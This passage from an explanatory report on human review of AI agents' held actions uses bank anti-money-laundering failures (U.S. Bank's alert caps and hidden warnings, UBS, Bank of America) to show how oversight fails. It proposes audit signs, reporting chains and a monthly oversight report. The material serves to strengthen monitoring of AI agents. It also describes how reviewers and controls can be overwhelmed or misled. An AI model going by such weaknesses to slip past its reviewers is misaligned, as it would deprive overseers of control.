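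Anyone who saw the two signatures could have believed that two people had checked the system. A better test of independence is whether the second person chose any of the evidence. An auditor of an agent queue should draw the sample directly from the logs, because a review team that picks its own files can leave out the bad ones. The auditor should also be able to cite at least one result that the team did not supply. In Houston, the staff who run the tests are separate from the laboratory sections and report directly to executive management. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time people, so a small company may have to borrow auditors from another department or hire them from outside.

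### Signs to watch between audits

Reid and colleagues recommend continuously tracking several measures, including how long reviewers spend on each item, how many items they approve per hour and whether they catch seeded errors. These measures can help the operator choose where to audit next, but they don't prove that a reviewer's work is poor. For example, if a sound reviewer would cross a limit by chance in one month out of 20, about one reviewer in a team of 20 sound reviewers will cross it each month.

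| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less time per decision than colleagues take | The reviewer is not opening the evidence | Simpler items, better files or more experience | Compare the same type of action, then re-examine the fastest releases |
| A long run of approvals | The reviewer approves by habit | Harm is rare, so careful reviewers have long runs too | Place seeded items in that reviewer's queue |
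| Reasons copied word for word | The reviewer did not examine each item | Many requests really are alike, such as monthly rent under one lease | Check whether the reason is true of each item |
| A fall in seeded-item detection | Tiredness, overload or declining care | Harder test items, or too few to judge | Give the same items to other reviewers with plenty of time |
| More decisions overturned on second review | Reviewers are making more mistakes | A stricter auditor, a new policy or more disputed items | Have a third person decide without seeing either answer |

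## Reporting to management and answering for failures

An audit that finds a failing queue changes nothing unless the result reaches someone who can hire reviewers, slow the agents or change the hold rule. That person is usually several levels above the queue, and people at each level in between may have reasons to understate the problem.

### How warnings were lost at U.S. Bank

At U.S. Bank, the AML officer reported to the chief compliance officer, who reported to the chief risk officer, who reported to the chief executive. People at the bottom of this chain knew for years that the bank's alert caps were a problem.

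When the bank stopped its below-threshold tests, the employee who wrote the committee's minutes deliberately left out the main reason, which was that the bank had too few investigators to act on the results. He knew the OCC could ask for the minutes and would disapprove, and he wanted to protect himself and his supervisor, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

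The AML officer reported the staff shortage in the December 2009 memo and asked the chief compliance officer for a meeting about it. He got no answer and asked again four months later. By 2013 he no longer ran the programme, and he told a colleague in senior management that it was meant to fool the OCC with "smoke and mirrors".

The bank had hired new compliance and AML officers in 2012, but the previous chief compliance officer had been promoted and still oversaw their work. He told them that the OCC knew all about the bank's monitoring, which discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps. According to FinCEN, when the new AML officer emailed him about unmonitored money transfers, he dismissed the concerns and rebuked the officer for putting them in an email.

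In 2013 the OCC's chief examiner encouraged the chief executive to speak to the new officers. The officers drafted a presentation in which they called the alert caps a "manipulation of system output" and warned of missed reports, fines and a large review of past transactions. The previous compliance chief cut the references to the caps and added good news about the programme.

In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents that showed monthly alert targets and the results of below-threshold tests. But it didn't disclose, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts, that it had set the limits to suit its staffing levels. A target of 500 alerts a month looks like an ordinary setting to anyone who doesn't know that. A report on an agent queue therefore needs to explain how the operator chose the threshold, as well as how many actions the reviewers checked.

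News can also fail to reach management even when no one hides it. FinCEN criticised Shinhan Bank America for failing to establish clear lines of communication between employees and the board, according to Jenner & Block, and the bank had trouble keeping a compliance officer. A new officer may not know which warnings the previous one sent.

### The fine on Michael LaFontaine

U.S. Bank and its parent paid about $613 million in 2018. They forfeited $453 million to the government and paid $75 million to the OCC and $70 million to FinCEN, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The Federal Reserve (2018) added $15 million and ordered the parent company to give examiners complete answers.

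In March 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. He had been the bank's chief compliance officer and chief operational risk officer. The fine was FinCEN's first penalty on a bank compliance officer, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020).

FinCEN found that LaFontaine had ignored multiple warnings about the alert caps from subordinates and regulators, according to Orrick's *Former Bank Executive Assessed $450,000 Penalty* (2020). The bank's records include such warnings. The 2009 memo to the chief compliance officer called the staff "stretched dangerously thin", and an OCC examiner repeatedly told bank officials that basing the amount of monitoring on the number of staff would get them into trouble.

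The trade association ACFCS reported that some compliance specialists thought the fine could even be illegal, because formally only AML officers and the board answer for gaps in a bank's programme. But under that rule, an executive between them could refuse requests for staff at no personal risk, while the officer who made the requests took the blame. It is fairer to hold responsible whoever knew about the problem and had the power to fix it. In an agent queue, the reviewer who released a harmful payment is the easiest person to blame, but the manager who left the team four people short may have done more to cause the loss.

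Personal liability may also make executives who fear a fine prefer not to receive written warnings, because a warning makes it harder to claim ignorance later. The employee who wrote the minutes at U.S. Bank was already leaving things out because he feared the consequences. An operator can reduce this incentive by treating a missing report as a more serious failure than an unfavorable one.

### Firms that failed again

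UBS Financial Services took years to make a repair it had promised. In 2018 FinCEN fined it $14.5 million. The firm had hired and kept too few AML staff, which led to a backlog of cases and late reports, and it had not properly monitored wire transfers in foreign currencies. UBS agreed to improve that monitoring but made no changes until 2021, and the new system did not work properly until 2023, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*.

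For four years, UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 transfers worth over $10.5 billion in total. One of its temporary measures was a spreadsheet with faulty code, which caused investigators to miss suspicious customers. UBS's leaders knew about the delay but did not tell FinCEN, which learned of the failures through a follow-up investigation after a regulatory examination. FinCEN fined UBS $125 million in August 2026. It will waive up to $15 million of the fine to offset what UBS spends on a look-back and an independent review, which gives UBS some financial reason to do them properly.

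Merrill Lynch's $7.5 million penalty in June 2026 followed SEC actions in 2017 and 2023 over suspicious activity reports. The conduct in the latest case ran from April 2020 to September 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*, so the 2023 action came in the middle of it. The 2017 action did not prevent the problem. Merrill and Bank of America stopped using the 20-point threshold about five months after the 2023 action, which may have prompted the change.

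In October 2026 Bank of America incurred about $1.21 billion in penalties. FinCEN's $1.2 billion penalty includes credit for a $750 million penalty from the OCC, and a separate sanctions settlement added $11.6 million. The headline figure in *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026) counts the OCC penalty twice.

The OCC found that Bank of America had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The AML officer and staff lacked necessary skills, and the bank's auditors missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. More than a year after agreeing to the OCC's December 2024 order, the bank had completed few of the important steps towards an effective programme and was still failing to pass on suspicious activity.

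Officials also said the bank had put revenue first while limiting compliance resources, and at times relied on police and other outsiders to identify suspicious activity (Brown, 2026, *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*). The bank replied that it had invested billions of dollars in technology, had thousands of employees fighting financial crime and was "far along" with the repairs.

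The Bank of America case is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks. The 2024 order required repairs but imposed no fine, and FinCEN's case covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025, most of it before the order. The case does show that an order to fix a queue can go largely unfulfilled for over a year.

These firms also come to notice because they failed again. A bank that fixed its queue after one penalty would not have received a second order, and U.S. Bank may be an example. By 2018 it had hired many more investigators, and FinCEN credited it with the ability to correct its faults. Much of that work came after the OCC had intervened but before the 2018 penalties, so close supervision may have mattered more than the fines.

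A rough calculation suggests why a large fine may not deter a bank. Suppose the 200 or so investigators that U.S. Bank later added would have cost $100,000 a year each. Doing without them for five years would have saved about $100 million. With penalties of $613 million, that saving would have exceeded the expected penalty if the chance of getting caught was below about one in six. The managers who kept the budget down also gained from the savings immediately, while shareholders paid the penalties years later.

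### Whether penalties make banks report too much

The strongest criticism of bank enforcement is that it leads banks to protect themselves by filing reports of little value. The economist Előd Takáts set out the argument in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). A bank that fails to report real laundering may have to pay a fine, but a needless report costs it little. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions it finds less and less suspicious. If it eventually reports everything, the authorities are no better able to pick out the laundering than if it had reported nothing. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report.

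US institutions file millions of reports each year and few lead to follow-up inquiries, which is compatible with Takáts's argument. But investigators can search the reports by name, so an extra report does not necessarily distract anyone. The argument is strongest where somebody has to read the reports one by one.

In the cases above, U.S. Bank, UBS and Bank of America were fined for the opposite fault, which was failing to examine suspicious transactions or reporting them late. A bank can do this and still file too many reports, because filing on a doubtful customer costs far less than investigating thousands more alerts. Lower fines might reduce the unnecessary reports, but they would also make it cheaper to employ too few investigators.

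Banks now also face some pressure not to close accounts. US prosecutors have reportedly issued subpoenas for the names of people whose accounts banks closed, and for the reasons, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). If the subpoenas lead to penalties, closing a doubtful customer's account will no longer be the safe choice it once seemed.

Reviewers of agents' actions can protect themselves by refusing or escalating. In the running example, 64 of the actions reviewed each day are doubtful, and 12 of those are harmful. If reviewers escalate only these 64 and managers have time to examine 60, the managers will see about 11 of the harmful actions. Now suppose a reviewer loses their job over a bad release, and the others start escalating 300 actions a day, 16 of them harmful. If the managers still examine 60, chosen more or less at random,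 they will see only about 3 harmful ones.

The other 240 actions will wait until they expire. If the default is to refuse, the harmful ones stay blocked, whereas laundering can continue if nobody reads the bank's report. But about 227 harmless requests a day also fail, and the departments that made them will press for a looser hold rule or bulk approval. An operator can discourage this by counting wrong refusals and needless escalations in each reviewer's accuracy score, a milder version of Takáts's fee. It should also avoid punishing a reviewer for a careful decision that turned out badly.

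### Judging a programme by its results

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would reserve enforcement mainly for serious or systemic failures and have regulators judge a bank's programme by how effective it is. It was still a proposal in July. The record penalty on Bank of America came after the proposal was issued, so a policy of overlooking small faults evidently still allows very large fines.

Effectiveness is hard to measure because no bank knows how much laundering it missed. A regulator who relied on yield would favour a bank that looked only at its most obvious cases.

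An operator of agents has better measures, including seeded test items and losses it can trace. But a team judged by these results can choose easy test items, just as a team judged on paperwork can fill in forms, so someone outside the team has to choose the items.

In its 2018 civil case against U.S. Bank, the U.S. Department of Justice sought an order requiring the bank to meet with FinCEN once a year for two years, explain why its staffing was sufficient and identify the independent tests of its alert handling. A manager who has to explain why 16 reviewers are enough must at least compare how many held actions they can review with how many there are.

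### Who answers for a bad release

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main rule on human review of AI, requires developers of *high-risk* systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation would struggle to show that it meets this requirement if its reviewers had eight minutes of work for every six minutes available.

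Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Many held actions will fall outside these rules. An agent that pays suppliers is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, so the company that runs it would usually bear only the loss from a bad payment. Where the Act applies, its fines fall mainly on companies, and it does not make the reviewer personally liable.

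The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to report *serious incidents*, such as a death or serious damage to property, generally within 15 days of learning of them. A company that uses the system must tell the developer about such incidents. A backlog of 50,000 held actions, or a test in which reviewers missed a third of the harmful items, does not count as a serious incident. For most queues, then, the company does not have to tell anyone outside about a failure before it causes harm, so it has to rely on its internal report for the oversight that examiners provide at banks.

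### What a monthly report should contain

Suppose the 16 reviewers in the running example finish a month of 21 working days. A flattering report could truthfully say that they completed 20,160 reviews at an average of six minutes each. The table gives a fuller account of the same month, with invented results for the tests and losses:

| Item | This month | Act if | Bank failure it could have exposed |
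|---|---|---|---|
| Held actions | 21,378 held: 20,160 reviewed, 300 released on timeout, 918 waiting | More than 480 are waiting | Block's growing backlog |
| Reviewers | 20 needed, 16 at work | Fewer than 18 are at work | U.S. Bank's staff shortage |
| Threshold | Set by risk; 15 of 300 actions just below it were harmful | The likely range is above the 2% break-even yield | U.S. Bank's caps |
| Seeded harmful items | 40 of 60 caught | Fewer than 48 are caught | Careless closing of alerts at Interactive Brokers |
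| Known harmful releases | 4, of which suppliers reported 3 | Outsiders find more than half | Bank of America's reliance on outside tips |
| Overdue repairs | Rule on changed bank details, 3 months late; no temporary check | Any repair is late without a working temporary check | UBS's delayed monitoring |
| Requests for staff | 4 reviewers requested 2 months ago; no answer | Any request is unanswered after 1 month | Unanswered memos at U.S. Bank |

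Every line in this example is past its limit. The figures in the first line have to add up, so that nobody can leave out the actions that ran without review or are still waiting. That line should also state the total number of actions the agents took (2.1 million here), because a steady number of held actions can hide a cap on holds if the agents are taking more and more actions.

A report should count a missing result as a failed one. U.S. Bank stopped its below-threshold tests when the results were bad, and a report that left out the tests would have looked better the following month. Changing a definition can also make a report look better. If the team starts counting an action as waiting only after its first day, the report should give the figure under both definitions for several months.

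An auditor outside the review team should take the figures directly from the logs and send the report to the team's manager and the executive responsible for risk at the same time. The manager can add comments but cannot edit or delete anything. The board or owner should receive the same report, because a separate summary would give someone another chance to remove the bad news. The head of the review team should also meet directly with the board or owner once a quarter.

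For every line past its limit, a named executive has to choose in writing whether to add reviewers, slow the agents or accept the risk until a set date. A busy executive could still accept the same risk every month without thinking, much as a tired reviewer approves payments, so an acceptance should be renewable only once. If the backlog is still above its limit after that, the agents should automatically slow to a pace the reviewers can handle, which in this example is about 94% of normal.
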